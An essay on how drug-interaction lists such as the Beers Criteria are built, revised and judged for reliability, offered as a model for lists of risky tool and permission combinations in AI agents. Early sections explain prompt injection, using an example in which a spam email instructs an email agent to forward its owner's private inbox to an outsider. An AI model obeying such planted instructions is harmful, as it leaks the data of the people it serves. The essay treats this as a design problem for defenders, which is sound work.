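# Lists of risky drug combinations for older patients as a model for listing risky tool and permission combinations in AI agents

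## Drug lists, AI agents and what makes a list reliable

Doctors and pharmacists use lists of drugs, and combinations of drugs, that older patients should usually avoid. The most widely cited is the Beers Criteria, an American list that experts revise every few years. A drug on such a list is called a potentially inappropriate medication (PIM) because its likely harm to an older patient usually outweighs its benefit. Since 2025, software developers and companies have published similar rules for AI agents, which are language models that take actions by calling tools, often over many steps. These rules name sets of abilities that a single agent should not have together. They have had very little use or testing, while the drug lists have had decades of both, so the record of the drug lists gives some idea of how far anyone could rely on the rules for agents.

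### Two risky combinations

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has back pain and anxiety. A pain specialist prescribes an opioid, and her family doctor prescribes a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for the anxiety. Each prescription may be reasonable on its own. But both drugs reduce activity in the central nervous system, and together they can leave her confused and unsteady, or slow her breathing dangerously.

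Split prescriptions like hers are common. Chua, Brummett and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Receipt of Overlapping Opioid and Benzodiazepine Prescriptions From Multiple Prescribers*, followed 529,053 American patients who had both drugs at once, 45.7% of them aged 65 or over. On 37.5% of the days of overlap, the prescriptions came from more than one prescriber. The rate of treated overdoses was 1.8 times higher on those days, at 7.0 per 100,000 days against 3.9 with a single prescriber. Most of that gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for doses, illnesses and other differences between the patients, leaving the odds about 1.2 times higher. Chua and colleagues suspect the remaining difference comes from poor coordination, with one doctor unaware of what the other has prescribed.

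Ignorance can't fully explain risky prescribing, though. Musich, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrent Use of Opioids with Other Central Nervous System-Active Medications*, studied 209,947 Americans aged 65 or over who used opioids for extended periods. Of those who also took a benzodiazepine, 60% got both drugs from the same provider, usually in primary care. Earlier interviews with physicians suggest a reason. They knew about the risk but said they had few other ways to treat pain, anxiety and insomnia. A list can help a doctor who hasn't noticed the second prescription, if a computer system has a record of it, but it helps much less when the doctor already knows the pair is risky and has no better treatment to offer.

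The same data show that checking drugs only in pairs can miss a risk. Patients who took an opioid with one other drug acting on the central nervous system had no more injurious falls and fractures than patients on opioids alone, but the odds were 18% higher for patients who took two or more such drugs with the opioid.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from anyone, searches its owner's private inbox for context, and sends replies. People have used mail programs that do each of these things for decades. In the example, an attacker sends a spam message with an instruction to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to an outside address. Email-Bot opens the message to summarize it and may then follow the instruction. The attack needs all three abilities, a combination the developer Simon Willison named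 the lethal trifecta. If Email-Bot needed its owner's approval to send anything, it could still read the spam and search the inbox, but it could not forward the private mail on its own.

### How two drugs interact

A drug–drug interaction occurs when taking one drug changes the effect of another. Pharmacologists distinguish two kinds.

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or removes another, raising or lowering its concentration. Nedin Ranković, Krtinić and colleagues (2026), in *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*, give the example of fentanyl, a strong opioid that the enzyme CYP3A4 helps break down. At the same fentanyl dose, a drug that blocks the enzyme can leave more fentanyl in the body, while one that stimulates it can leave less, and the pain may return.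 A different enzyme, CYP2D6, helps convert codeine into its active form, so blocking that enzyme can make codeine less effective.

In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the drugs act on the same body function without changing each other's concentrations, and their effects add up, reinforce each other or cancel out. The opioid and the benzodiazepine interact this way. An antidepressant, a bladder drug and an antihistamine can too, because each slightly blocks acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the nervous system. Together they can cause confusion or constipation, even if the level of each drug in the blood is normal. *Molecular Aspects of Geriatric Pharmacotherapy* calls this slower build-up one of the most common problems in treating older people. Nothing about the three complaints being treated would lead a doctor to connect them, which is a large part of the case for listing the combination.

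### Agents, tools and sessions

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending an email. A permission sets what a tool or agent may reach or change. Two agents with the same email tool can pose very different risks if one may write to any address and the other only to its owner's colleagues. A useful list therefore has to cover both tools and permissions. A tool combination is the set of tools and permissions available to one agent in one session.

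A session is one continuous run of an agent in which everything it has read can affect what it does next. The model works from a single body of text, its context window, which holds the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. A spam message the agent read at the start of the session is still in the context window when it drafts an email an hour later. Starting a new session with an empty context window removes the message.

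That shared text makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent then follows them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the owner's request and the stranger's email end up in one sequence of text, where a model cannot reliably distinguish which instructions carry authority. A model also doesn't behave identically every time, so a malicious message may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models.

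Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Programs called servers supply the tools. One server might offer a calendar and another a company's code. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the standard to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. Its use has grown quickly. The project's announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the company's own directory.

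A person who adds a calendar server and then an email server creates a combination that neither server's author chose or can see. This is the same problem as with the two doctors. The Model Context Protocol project describes a tool called search_emails as neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on the other tools in the session. The model also chooses which tools to call as it works. The protocol's specification says that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require any particular way of asking.

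(The word "session" has a second, narrower meaning in this field. Until July 2026 MCP had sessions of its own, which tied a series of requests to one server. The current version has dropped them, and each request now travels separately. The agent's session remains, since the model still carries what one tool returned into its call to the next.)

### Explicit and implicit criteria

The Beers Criteria are explicit criteria, meaning a fixed written list that people can apply with little or no case-by-case judgment. *Multiple diseases and polypharmacy in the elderly* (Nobili, Garattini and Mannucci, 2011) describes how experts draw up such lists by consensus, naming drugs to avoid in older people generally or in those with a particular disease. Implicit criteria are questions that guide an expert's judgment of one patient's whole treatment. The best-known set, the Medication Appropriateness Index,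 has ten questions that the reviewer asks about each drug, including whether there is a good reason for it, whether it works for the condition and whether the dose is right.

Experts who review prescriptions using a set of questions find more problems than lists do. In *Potentially inappropriate prescriptions according to explicit and implicit criteria*, a study of patients with several illnesses and many medicines, a question-based index detected more inappropriate prescribing than explicit lists did, but it was more complex to apply and hard to automate. The title of another study, *Majority of drug-related problems identified during medication review are not associated with STOPP/START criteria*, gives its main finding; STOPP/START is the main European list. Expert review is slow, though, while a computer can check every prescription in a hospital against a list overnight. *Defining, identifying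 and addressing problematic polypharmacy within multimorbidity in primary care*, which draws on 157 articles about patients taking many medicines, includes reports from practitioners that a full review is impossible in a ten-minute appointment.

The same choice exists for agents. An explicit rule might forbid any agent from combining permissions to read outside mail, search a private inbox and write to any address in the same session, and a program could check for this combination before the agent starts. In an implicit review, a security engineer would ask who can get text in front of the agent, what is the worst thing it could send and to whom, and whether the job needs all three abilities. The engineer might spot a danger that no list includes, or approve a set-up that the rule would have blocked. But a second engineer might disagree, and a company with ten thousand agents would need many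 engineers to review them all.

Medicine usually combines the two approaches. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* (Aro, Wojszel and colleagues, 2026) treats a flag from an explicit list as a signal for clinical review and warns against stopping the drug automatically.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a list reliable may mean any of four things, and a list can do well on one but badly on the others.

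A list is reliable in one sense if two people who apply it to the same case get the same result. Explicit criteria usually achieve this because they leave little to judgment. It is also the easiest kind of reliability to achieve, since users would agree perfectly on a rule against every drug whose name begins with M. Agreement between two users of one list also doesn't show that different lists agree. The polypharmacy article summarizes a review of 36 explicit tools that together listed 907 drugs and drug classes. Only 44 drugs and 4 classes appeared in a majority of the tools. Nobili and colleagues cite a study of 900 older hospital patients in six European countries in which the rate of potentially inappropriate prescribing ranged from 22% to 77%, depending on the criteria.

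A list can also be called reliable if it catches most of the harmful cases. Sensitivity measures this as the share of harmful cases that the list flags. It is difficult to measure because somebody has to decide which cases were harmful without using the list. *Potentially inappropriate medication use among geriatric patients in primary care setting* reports a sensitivity of 58.3% for the 2015 Beers Criteria and 68.6% for the second version of STOPP, both measured against the Medication Appropriateness Index, a structured expert review. These figures show how often the lists caught what that review caught, not how often they caught drugs that went on to injure someone.

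A list can also be reliable in the sense that most of its flags are right. This is measured by positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Nedin Ranković and colleagues ran the medicines of 49 cancer patients on long-term opioids through Lexicomp, a commercial interaction database. It flagged 48 of them at the level "consider therapy modification", while only two patients had a combination at the level "avoid". Some of the flagged pairs were drugs that doctors had combined on purpose in standard chemotherapy regimens. The study did not track injuries, so it can't be used to calculate a positive predictive value. Still, a flag that applies to 98% of patients gives a doctor little help in deciding which ones to worry about.

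The last meaning is that using the list reduces harm, which is what patients care about. For drugs, that means fewer adverse drug events, which are harms that result from using a drug. A list can be reliable in the other three senses without reducing harm, because the doctor may override the warning or switch to a substitute that is just as bad. Aro and colleagues find more consistent evidence that reviews and criteria improve prescribing than that they prevent deaths, falls or hospital stays.

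### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 agent set-ups and 50 of them are harmful, meaning that each would leak private data within a year if nobody changed it. A list of risky tool combinations flags 200 set-ups, including 40 of the harmful ones.

| Invented figures | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

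The list flags 40 of the 50 harmful set-ups and misses 10, so its sensitivity is 80%. It flags 200 set-ups in total, of which 160 are false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 20%.

Whether that is a good list depends on what happens after a flag. The list is informative, since a flagged set-up has a 20% chance of being harmful, sixteen times the 1.25% chance for an unflagged one. If a flag leads to a five-minute check by somebody competent, finding 40 leaks in 200 checks seems well worth the effort. If a flag blocks the agent outright, 160 teams lose a working tool without preventing any harm, and some of them will look for a way around the list.

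Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common harm is. The list in this example catches 80% of harmful set-ups and wrongly flags about 17% of harmless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 set-ups were harmful, it would raise 400 correct flags and about 84 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 83%. If only 5 were harmful, it would raise 4 correct flags and about 168 false ones, for a value of roughly 2%. Testing a list on a collection made up half of known attacks will therefore overstate its positive predictive value for ordinary agents, where harm is less common.

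The real drug figures show the same effect. In the primary care study, the Beers Criteria did worse than the invented list on both measures, with a sensitivity of 58.3% and wrong flags on 38.7% of the acceptable cases. Yet these figures imply that about 81% of the Beers flags agreed with the expert index. This is because 73.6% of cases had something inappropriate according to the index, so even a fairly inaccurate list would be right most of the time.

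These calculations leave out how people respond to the warnings. Suppose that users of the invented list, tired of false alarms, override nine in ten warnings, correct and false alike. The list still flags 40 of the 50 leaks, a sensitivity of 80%, but only 4 leaks are stopped.

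## How the Beers Criteria are written and revised

A doctor's trust in a flag from the Beers Criteria should depend partly on how the drug got onto the list. A dozen experts decide which drugs to list by reading several hundred studies and voting. They document the procedure in enough detail that someone writing a list of risky tool combinations for AI agents could copy it, though finding studies to review would be harder.

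### From nursing homes to all older adults

Mark Beers, a geriatrician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues published the first version of the Beers Criteria in 1991, for nursing home residents only. According to Firebaugh (2026), in *Medications-Beers Criteria*, the purpose was to reduce inappropriate prescribing and adverse drug events. Beers extended the criteria to all older adults in 1997, and a group from several health professions revised them in 2003. After his death, the American Geriatrics Society took over the list and published new editions in 2012, 2015, 2019 and 2023. *Polypharmacy Management in the Older Adults* describes the list as the longest-running set of explicit criteria for older patients.

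Another edition was due in 2026. PharMerica's *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* (2026) calls it a year "slated for an update", and the American Geriatrics Society's *AGS Beers Criteria Feedback Survey* invites comments on the 2023 edition to inform future revisions. But the society's late-summer newsletter (American Geriatrics Society, 2026) reports two new position statements and no new Beers Criteria, so the 2023 edition still seems to be current. Its literature search ended in May 2022, which makes its newest evidence about four and a half years old.

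### How the 2023 panel worked

*American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria® for potentially inappropriate medication* (Beers Criteria Update Expert Panel, 2023) describes nearly two years of work, from December 2020 to November 2022. The panel had 12 voting members from medicine, nursing and pharmacy, 10 of whom had worked on the 2019 edition. Three more people took part without a vote, one from the federal agency that runs Medicare and two from organizations that develop measures of care quality.

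Members declared conflicts of interest and stayed out of discussions where they had one. Two of the three chairs were consultants to the company behind Lexicomp, the interaction database that Nedin Ranković and colleagues used. That isn't surprising in a small field, but it means the Beers list and the commercial databases are not entirely independent of each other.

The panel searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work published between June 2017 and May 2022. It combined the names of drugs and conditions with phrases such as "adverse drug events" and limited the search to English-language studies of people aged 65 and over. The search found 33,965 references. Panelists reviewed 7,352 abstracts, read 1,574 papers in full and put 451 of them into evidence tables, about 1.3% of the references found. They kept another 148 as background.

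The panel excluded case reports, case series, letters and editorials. A case report describes what happened to one patient, so it can't show how often the same thing happens to others, and it usually can't show that the drug was the cause. The drawback of excluding case reports is that a rare interaction may appear in them long before anybody runs a larger study. The same rule would be hard to apply to a list of tool combinations for AI agents. A demonstration that one attack worked on one agent is much like a case report, and a panel that excluded all such demonstrations might have little evidence left to review.

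Before turning to the new papers, the panel voted on the existing 2019 criteria. It used a Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously, discuss the results and vote again. Each member rated every criterion on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If three or more of the 12 members chose "unsure" or lower, the group discussed the criterion and a smaller workgroup considered revising it. The panel still checked the criteria that passed the vote.

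Anonymity lets a panel member question a rule without contradicting its author in front of the others, which is useful because most members are judging their own earlier work. It does not help them catch a mistake they all share. The panel considers its members' long experience a strength, and some had been revising the list since 2003.

Four workgroups then divided up the criteria. Each began with a worksheet describing the evidence it would ideally want: which harms mattered, in which patients, and compared with which other treatment. The worksheets weren't binding, but they gave members a way to judge a paper that didn't depend on whether they liked its conclusion. The workgroups chose papers for their sound methods, relevance to older people and fit with the worksheet. They favored systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, because the panel didn't have the resources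 to do its own. The evidence table records each chosen paper's design, participants, findings and signs of quality.

The workgroups used these tables, the findings of earlier editions and their own clinical judgment to propose keeping, changing, removing or adding criteria. The full panel discussed the proposals and held a second anonymous vote, using the same scale and generally the same three-vote rule.

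Near the end of the revision, the American Geriatrics Society opened a draft of its *Updated 2022 AGS Beers Criteria® for Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use* (2022) to public comment from November 10 to December 9, 2022. It also asked 47 organizations for expert review. The society received 58 forms with more than 200 comments, and the panel revised the draft in response. After peer review, the society's journal published the final version in May 2023.

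### The two ratings

Each criterion carries two ratings. The first, quality of evidence, expresses how far the studies can be trusted:

- **High:** usually at least one well-run randomized trial, with consistent results that apply directly to the patients in question. Further research is very unlikely to change the panel's confidence in the result.
- **Moderate:** randomized trials with important limitations, or well-designed studies that compare groups of patients without randomizing them. Further research will probably affect the panel's confidence and may change the estimate.
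- **Low:** typically observational studies with a risk of bias, although the panel can rate such studies higher in some circumstances. Further research will probably change the estimate.

When choosing a rating, the panel also considers whether the studies agree, how precise their estimates are, and whether researchers may have published only some of their results.

The second rating, strength of recommendation, is strong if the harms clearly outweigh the benefits and weak if they may not. In setting it, the panel considers the quality of the evidence, but also the frequency and severity of the harm, the benefits of the drug and its members' own clinical judgment.

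### Five categories and twelve combinations

The panel sorts its criteria into five categories:

1. Drugs that most older people should avoid, such as benzodiazepines and older antihistamines like diphenhydramine.
2. Drugs that people with a particular disease should avoid, such as the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide in Parkinson's disease.
3. Drugs to use with caution, such as the anticoagulant dabigatran.
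4. Combinations of drugs to avoid.
5. Drugs to avoid or give in a smaller dose when a patient's kidneys work poorly, such as gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain.

Most of the Beers Criteria concern single drugs. The table of combinations has only 12 rows, and the panel notes that it doesn't list every interaction that matters for older people. A few combinations are listed in other categories. In 2023, the panel moved its warning against taking warfarin, an anticoagulant, with painkillers like ibuprofen into the entry on those painkillers.

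| Combination | Main risk | Exceptions and further advice |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid and benzodiazepine | Overdose and other adverse events | None |
| Opioid and gabapentin or pregabalin | Severe sedation, slowed breathing, death | Acceptable, with caution, when replacing an opioid or reducing its dose |
| Two or more drugs that block acetylcholine | Cognitive decline, delirium, falls, fractures | Use as few as possible |
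| Three or more drugs acting on the central nervous system | Falls and fractures | Use as few as possible |
| Lithium and any of three related types of blood-pressure or heart drug (ACE inhibitors, ARBs, ARNIs) | Lithium poisoning | Monitor lithium levels |
| Lithium and a loop diuretic | Lithium poisoning | Monitor lithium levels |
| Phenytoin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Phenytoin poisoning | None |
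| Theophylline and cimetidine | Theophylline poisoning | None |
| Theophylline and ciprofloxacin | Theophylline poisoning | None |
| Warfarin and amiodarone, any of several antibiotics, or an SSRI antidepressant | Bleeding | If a patient needs both, monitor clotting closely |
| Two drugs that block the renin–angiotensin system, or one of these and a potassium-sparing diuretic | High potassium | Applies to routine use in patients with moderate or worse kidney disease |
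| Certain alpha-blockers and a loop diuretic | Urinary incontinence | Applies to women, unless their conditions call for both |

The first four rows concern drugs that affect the brain. The top one is the pair that the 74-year-old woman with back pain and anxiety was taking. The third and fourth limit the number of drugs instead of naming a pair. The rule on the central nervous system covers seven types of drug: anti-seizure drugs, antidepressants, antipsychotics, benzodiazepines, the similar sleeping pills known as Z-drugs, opioids and muscle relaxants. Taking any three together breaks the rule. For example, a patient who takes the antidepressant sertraline, the sleeping pill zolpidem and an opioid breaks it. A program that checked her drugs two at a time would find nothing, because none of the rows about pairs applies to her. The threshold of three matches the one that Musich and colleagues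 found in long-term opioid users.

In each of the next five rows, one drug has a small margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one. Lithium treats bipolar disorder, phenytoin treats epilepsy and theophylline treats lung disease, and the drug paired with each can leave too much of it in the body. Warfarin has a similar problem, and the result is bleeding. Doctors can track the danger with a blood test for lithium and warfarin, and the panel adds monitoring to its advice for both.

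The last two rows depend on the patient. The same two drugs may be acceptable for a man with healthy kidneys but a bad idea for someone else, so a program needs information about the patient as well as a list of prescriptions. *Polypharmacy Management in the Older Adults* notes that the criteria contain too many drugs to turn easily into a simple checklist, and that users need software to get the full benefit.

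### Strong advice on moderate evidence

The panel rated the evidence as high for only one of the 12 rows, the rule against taking three or more drugs that act on the central nervous system. It raised that rating in the 2023 edition. The other 11 rows have evidence rated moderate, but all 12 carry a strong recommendation.

This is possible because someone can be unsure how large a risk is and still be sure that it isn't worth taking. Suppose (with invented figures) that studies estimate one extra death a year for every 1,000 patients on a pair of drugs, but the true figure could be between one in 500 and one in 5,000. If another treatment works about as well without that risk, a doctor should avoid the pair wherever the true figure falls in that range.

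In other entries, the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence differ more widely. The panel strongly recommends against long-term preventive use of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, despite low-quality evidence, because the drug may damage the lungs, liver and nerves and safer ones exist. For older people who faint, the panel recommends only weakly against certain alpha-blockers and antipsychotics, despite high-quality evidence that they lower blood pressure on standing, because that harm may not outweigh the drugs' benefits.

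The panel says better evidence is scarce because few clinical trials are done in older adults, and some trials include too few of them to analyze separately. It often had to rely on observational studies for evidence of harm. These can be misleading because patients who receive a risky combination are often sicker to begin with.

A strong rating is also less informative than it seems. When every row has the same rating, doctors can't use it to judge which of two warnings matters more. The rating also rests partly on clinical judgment, which readers can't check against the evidence tables as they can a claim about a study. Still, keeping the two ratings separate would be useful in a list for agents. Its authors could reasonably advise strongly against a tool combination without a randomized trial, as long as the possible damage was severe and a safer arrangement did the job nearly as well,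 but they would have to say openly that the evidence was weak.

### How entries change

The 2023 edition made ten additions. In the list of drug combinations, the panel added muscle relaxants to the three-drug rule, SSRI antidepressants to the warfarin row, and two more types of blood-pressure or heart drug to the lithium row. The panel also advised against starting patients on warfarin as the first choice for most cases of atrial fibrillation or blood clots in the veins, because newer anticoagulants cause less major bleeding and work at least as well.

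Other entries became stricter. The panel used to advise caution with aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke, and it now advises older people against starting it for that purpose. It also extended a warning about long-acting sulfonylureas to all sulfonylureas, a group of diabetes drugs.

The panel made most of the removals to "declutter" the tables, not for safety reasons, and it still considers those drugs inappropriate. For the first time, it systematically checked how many people in the United States were taking each drug. It usually removed a drug from the main tables if fewer than 4,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over had received it in 2020, or if it was no longer on sale. This took 28 entries out of the category of drugs that most older people should avoid.

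One of them is flurazepam, an old sleeping pill. Flurazepam is a benzodiazepine, and an entry for a drug class covers every drug in it, even those the table doesn't name. A careful reader would still avoid flurazepam, but a program that searched the main tables for its name would not find it. People who write lists for agents must likewise choose between naming particular tools and describing what a tool can do, and a list of names goes out of date whenever somebody releases a new tool.

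The 2019 edition had advised against apixaban, an anticoagulant, in patients with very poor kidney function (a creatinine clearance below 25 milliliters per minute). The panel removed it from the kidney table in 2023 because newer evidence and clinical experience supported its safe use in these patients, including those with end-stage kidney disease. Apixaban was the only drug in the 2023 table of removals that the panel dropped because it had turned out to be safer than previously thought.

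The studies' findings may explain why there were ten additions and one such removal. But the search method may also have contributed, because it combined drug names with phrases about adverse events, and researchers have more reason to report a harm than its absence. Revising a list this way probably makes it easier to identify new dangers than to identify false alarms already on the list.

### What "avoid" means

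Beers and his colleagues wrote in 1991 that doctors should avoid a listed drug "except under unusual circumstances", and the 2023 panel still uses "avoid" in that sense. One such circumstance is when a safer drug has already failed to help the patient. "Avoid" does not mean a ban unless the drug's own label contains one. The panel uses the milder phrase "use with caution" for drugs that worry it less or where the evidence is thinner.

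Many entries include exceptions. For example, benzodiazepines may be appropriate for seizures, alcohol withdrawal or severe generalized anxiety disorder, among other uses. If the 74-year-old woman's anxiety is severe enough, this exception could cover her benzodiazepine on its own, but the entry on taking a benzodiazepine with an opioid has no exception. Some entries also treat starting a drug differently from continuing it, so a patient who has taken warfarin for years with good control may reasonably stay on it. The criteria do not apply to hospice or end-of-life care.

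Even with these exceptions, the panel calls the criteria "a blunt instrument" because it cannot describe every special case. For most drugs, the criteria give the same flag to a fit 66-year-old and a frail 90-year-old, although the older patient is far more likely to come to harm. The panel found too little evidence for most entries to set a different age limit or adjust for frailty. It also generally did not consider drug prices in its decisions, though it acknowledged that some patients can't afford the safer drug.

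The panel also says that nobody should use the criteria punitively, partly because anyone who scores doctors automatically has to work from electronic records, which often lack the diagnosis, the reason for the prescription or a measure of kidney function. Without that information, a justified exception would look the same as a mistake. A program that checks permissions has a similar limitation, since it can determine whether an agent is able to send email but not whether the job requires it.

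This warning is hard to reconcile with some uses of the list. The panel intends it partly for evaluating the quality of care. The American Geriatrics Society's *AGS News* (2026) presents checking patients' medicines against the Beers Criteria as one way for hospitals to meet a new Medicare quality measure, in a program that ties reporting to payment. The measure assesses whether a hospital has suitable systems in place and does not grade individual prescriptions, so it isn't punitive in the sense the panel seems to fear. But once payment is involved, administrators have a reason to prefer fewer flags, whether or not the flagged prescriptions were wrong. The panel also asks insurers not to restrict access to listed drugs excessively.

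### The 2025 list of alternatives

A doctor who knows that a drug is risky still has to treat the patient's pain or insomnia. In July 2025 the American Geriatrics Society published a companion list of alternative treatments, its first since 2015. In the society's *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025), Todd Semla, one of the panel's chairs, says the panel looked for places where clinicians were likely to have trouble with the criteria.

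*Alternative Treatments to Selected Medications in the 2023 American Geriatrics Society Beers Criteria®* (Steinman, 2025) presents a list of alternatives covering 30 criteria and 21 conditions. The panel had 19 members, six of them from the 2023 panel. Non-drug treatments are generally listed before drugs because they are often the better first choice and doctors often overlook them. For itching from dry skin, for example, the list suggests moisturizer twice a day, short lukewarm showers and a humidifier instead of an older antihistamine.

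The evidence behind these suggestions is less systematic than that behind the criteria. The panel worked mostly from existing guidelines, usually three or four for each area, which its members chose by judgment. It took a preliminary vote by voice, so members could hear how their colleagues voted, and approved the final version by email.

The panel took up only the two opioid rows among the 12 rows of combinations: opioids with benzodiazepines, and opioids with gabapentin or pregabalin. Doctors who knowingly prescribe an opioid with a benzodiazepine can start with the alternatives list, but it does not rank most of the options, and they still have to work out which one suits the patient.

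## How pharmacologists establish that two drugs interact

The Beers panel gave the same two ratings to two pairs in its table of combinations, although the evidence for each was very different. The evidence against taking opioids with benzodiazepines comes mainly from the records of hundreds of thousands of patients, some of whom overdosed. For theophylline and ciprofloxacin, the evidence began with blood samples from small groups of volunteers.

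### Two drugs that slow breathing

When a person breathes too little, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and the brain normally responds by speeding up breathing. In a 2016 letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how opioids and benzodiazepines both weaken this reflex. Opioids act mainly on mu-opioid receptors in the nervous system and dull the response to both high carbon dioxide and low oxygen. Benzodiazepines strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical messenger that quiets nerve cells. At usual doses they barely affect breathing in healthy people, but higher doses dull the response to carbon dioxide and relax the muscles of the upper airway, so the airway can close.

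This makes the danger easy to predict, but it doesn't show how often patients on ordinary doses die from the combination. A randomized trial designed to count overdoses would be unethical, so researchers have relied on medical and pharmacy records.

Researchers compared 2,400 US veterans who died of a drug overdose with a random sample of about 420,000 others, all of whom had received opioids for pain between 2004 and 2009. About half of the deaths happened while the veteran had current prescriptions for both an opioid and a benzodiazepine. According to the FDA's public warning (2016), the risk of a fatal overdose was 3.86 times as high for veterans with a current benzodiazepine prescription as for those who had never had one.

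Benzodiazepines can't account for all of that increase in risk. Veterans taking them had more depression, anxiety and addiction, each of which raises the risk of overdose. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only as far as the records allowed. Comparing current users with former users is more informative. Veterans whose benzodiazepine prescriptions had ended still had 2.33 times the risk of those who had never had one. Dividing the current users' 3.86 by 2.33 gives a ratio of about 1.7 for current against former users. That ratio could be too low, because some former users probably had leftover pills, or too high, because current users may have been more seriously ill.

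*Association between concurrent use of prescription opioids and benzodiazepines and overdose* (Sun, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) used insurance claims from 315,428 Americans who filled an opioid prescription between 2001 and 2013. After adjustment, 2.42% of patients with overlapping opioid and benzodiazepine prescriptions visited an emergency department or were admitted to hospital for an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 1.16% of patients on opioids without a benzodiazepine, an odds ratio of 2.14.

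Sun and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to produce this result. If 75% of the patients on both drugs had some unrecorded trait that no other patients had, that trait would need to multiply the odds of overdose by at least 2.4 to explain the whole association. They think this unlikely, because every trait they could measure was spread far more evenly. Depression was the most uneven, at 17% against 4%.

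*Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, raises a different objection. Doctors in this study diagnosed overdose by judgment and did not have to confirm it by giving naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. A doctor who sees both drugs on a confused patient's chart may be quicker to diagnose an overdose, which could well have inflated the odds ratio. The objection applies less to the study of veterans, which counted deaths from an overdose of any drug.

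Other researchers have reported much larger effects. In a North Carolina study, the death rate from opioid overdose was ten times as high among patients who received both drugs, at 7.0 per 10,000 person-years against 0.7. But as Sun and colleagues point out, that study counted anyone who got both drugs within a year, whether or not the prescriptions overlapped.

The risk also seems to depend on timing. Hernandez, He and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure-Response Association Between Concurrent Opioid and Benzodiazepine Use*, followed 71,248 Medicare patients and adjusted for the number of prescribers, which the two earlier studies had not done. The risk of overdose was 5.05 times that of opioids alone during the first 90 days on both drugs, 1.87 times from day 91 to day 180, and no higher after that. From day 271 onward the ratio was only 0.19, probably because patients who tolerated the pair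 badly had overdosed or stopped by then and the rest had grown used to it, and surely not because benzodiazepines protect people. Patients in their first 90 days were also ten years older on average than those past day 270, and 27% of them had dementia, compared with 11% of the later group.

None of these researchers included a group who took benzodiazepines alone, so they can show that adding a benzodiazepine to an opioid is associated with more overdoses, but not that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks. That second claim depends on the pharmacology. The first claim matters more to a doctor whose patient already takes an opioid. My best reading of the numbers is that the risk of overdose roughly doubles, with a larger increase in the early weeks.

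### The boxed warning and what followed

On August 31, 2016, the FDA required boxed warnings, its strongest kind, on opioid painkillers, opioid cough medicines and benzodiazepines. Under the warnings, doctors should prescribe opioid painkillers with benzodiazepines only to patients with no adequate alternative, use the lowest dose for the shortest time, and watch for sedation and slow breathing. They should avoid prescribing opioid cough medicines with benzodiazepines.

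The health officials had petitioned for a warning six months earlier. The FDA agreed with them but found serious limitations in most of the studies they had sent, and based its decision largely on four others. Two of these showed increases in joint prescribing and in emergency visits and deaths involving both drugs. Only the North Carolina and veterans' studies linked each patient's prescriptions to that patient's outcomes.

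The FDA held back on opioids that treat addiction because their benefits are different. A later systematic review, *Clinical Outcomes of Benzodiazepine Prescribing for People Receiving Opioid Agonist Treatment*, supports that caution. Adding a benzodiazepine was associated with 75–90% more deaths from all causes, but patients who received one may have stayed in treatment longer.

Joint prescribing fell after the warning. Healio's *Opioid, benzodiazepine coprescription slightly declines after boxed warning* (2019) reports that an estimated 316,000 fewer patients were on both drugs by December 2017, a relative drop of 17.9%. NEJM Journal Watch reports that joint prescriptions fell by 42% over four years, from 5 million to 3 million a year.

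The warning can't account for all of that decline. Opioid prescriptions fell by 23% over the same four years and benzodiazepine prescriptions by 14%. If doctors had cut back on each drug independently, the overlap would still have shrunk by about 34% (0.77 × 0.86 = 0.66). The decline had also started before the warning. *Physician Prescribing of Opioids to Patients at Increased Risk of Overdose* shows that new opioid prescriptions to benzodiazepine users fell from 351 per 1,000 people in 2010 to 172 in 2015.

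A second complication is that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised against the combination in March 2016, five months before the FDA acted, so nobody can say how much of the change in prescribing is due to each document. *Rates of Physician Coprescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines* (Jeffery, Hooten and colleagues, 2019) found that among older long-term opioid users, the share of months with both drugs had been rising by about 1.1 percentage points a year and then began falling at about the same rate. The reversal is real but small, given that about a quarter of those months involved both drugs.

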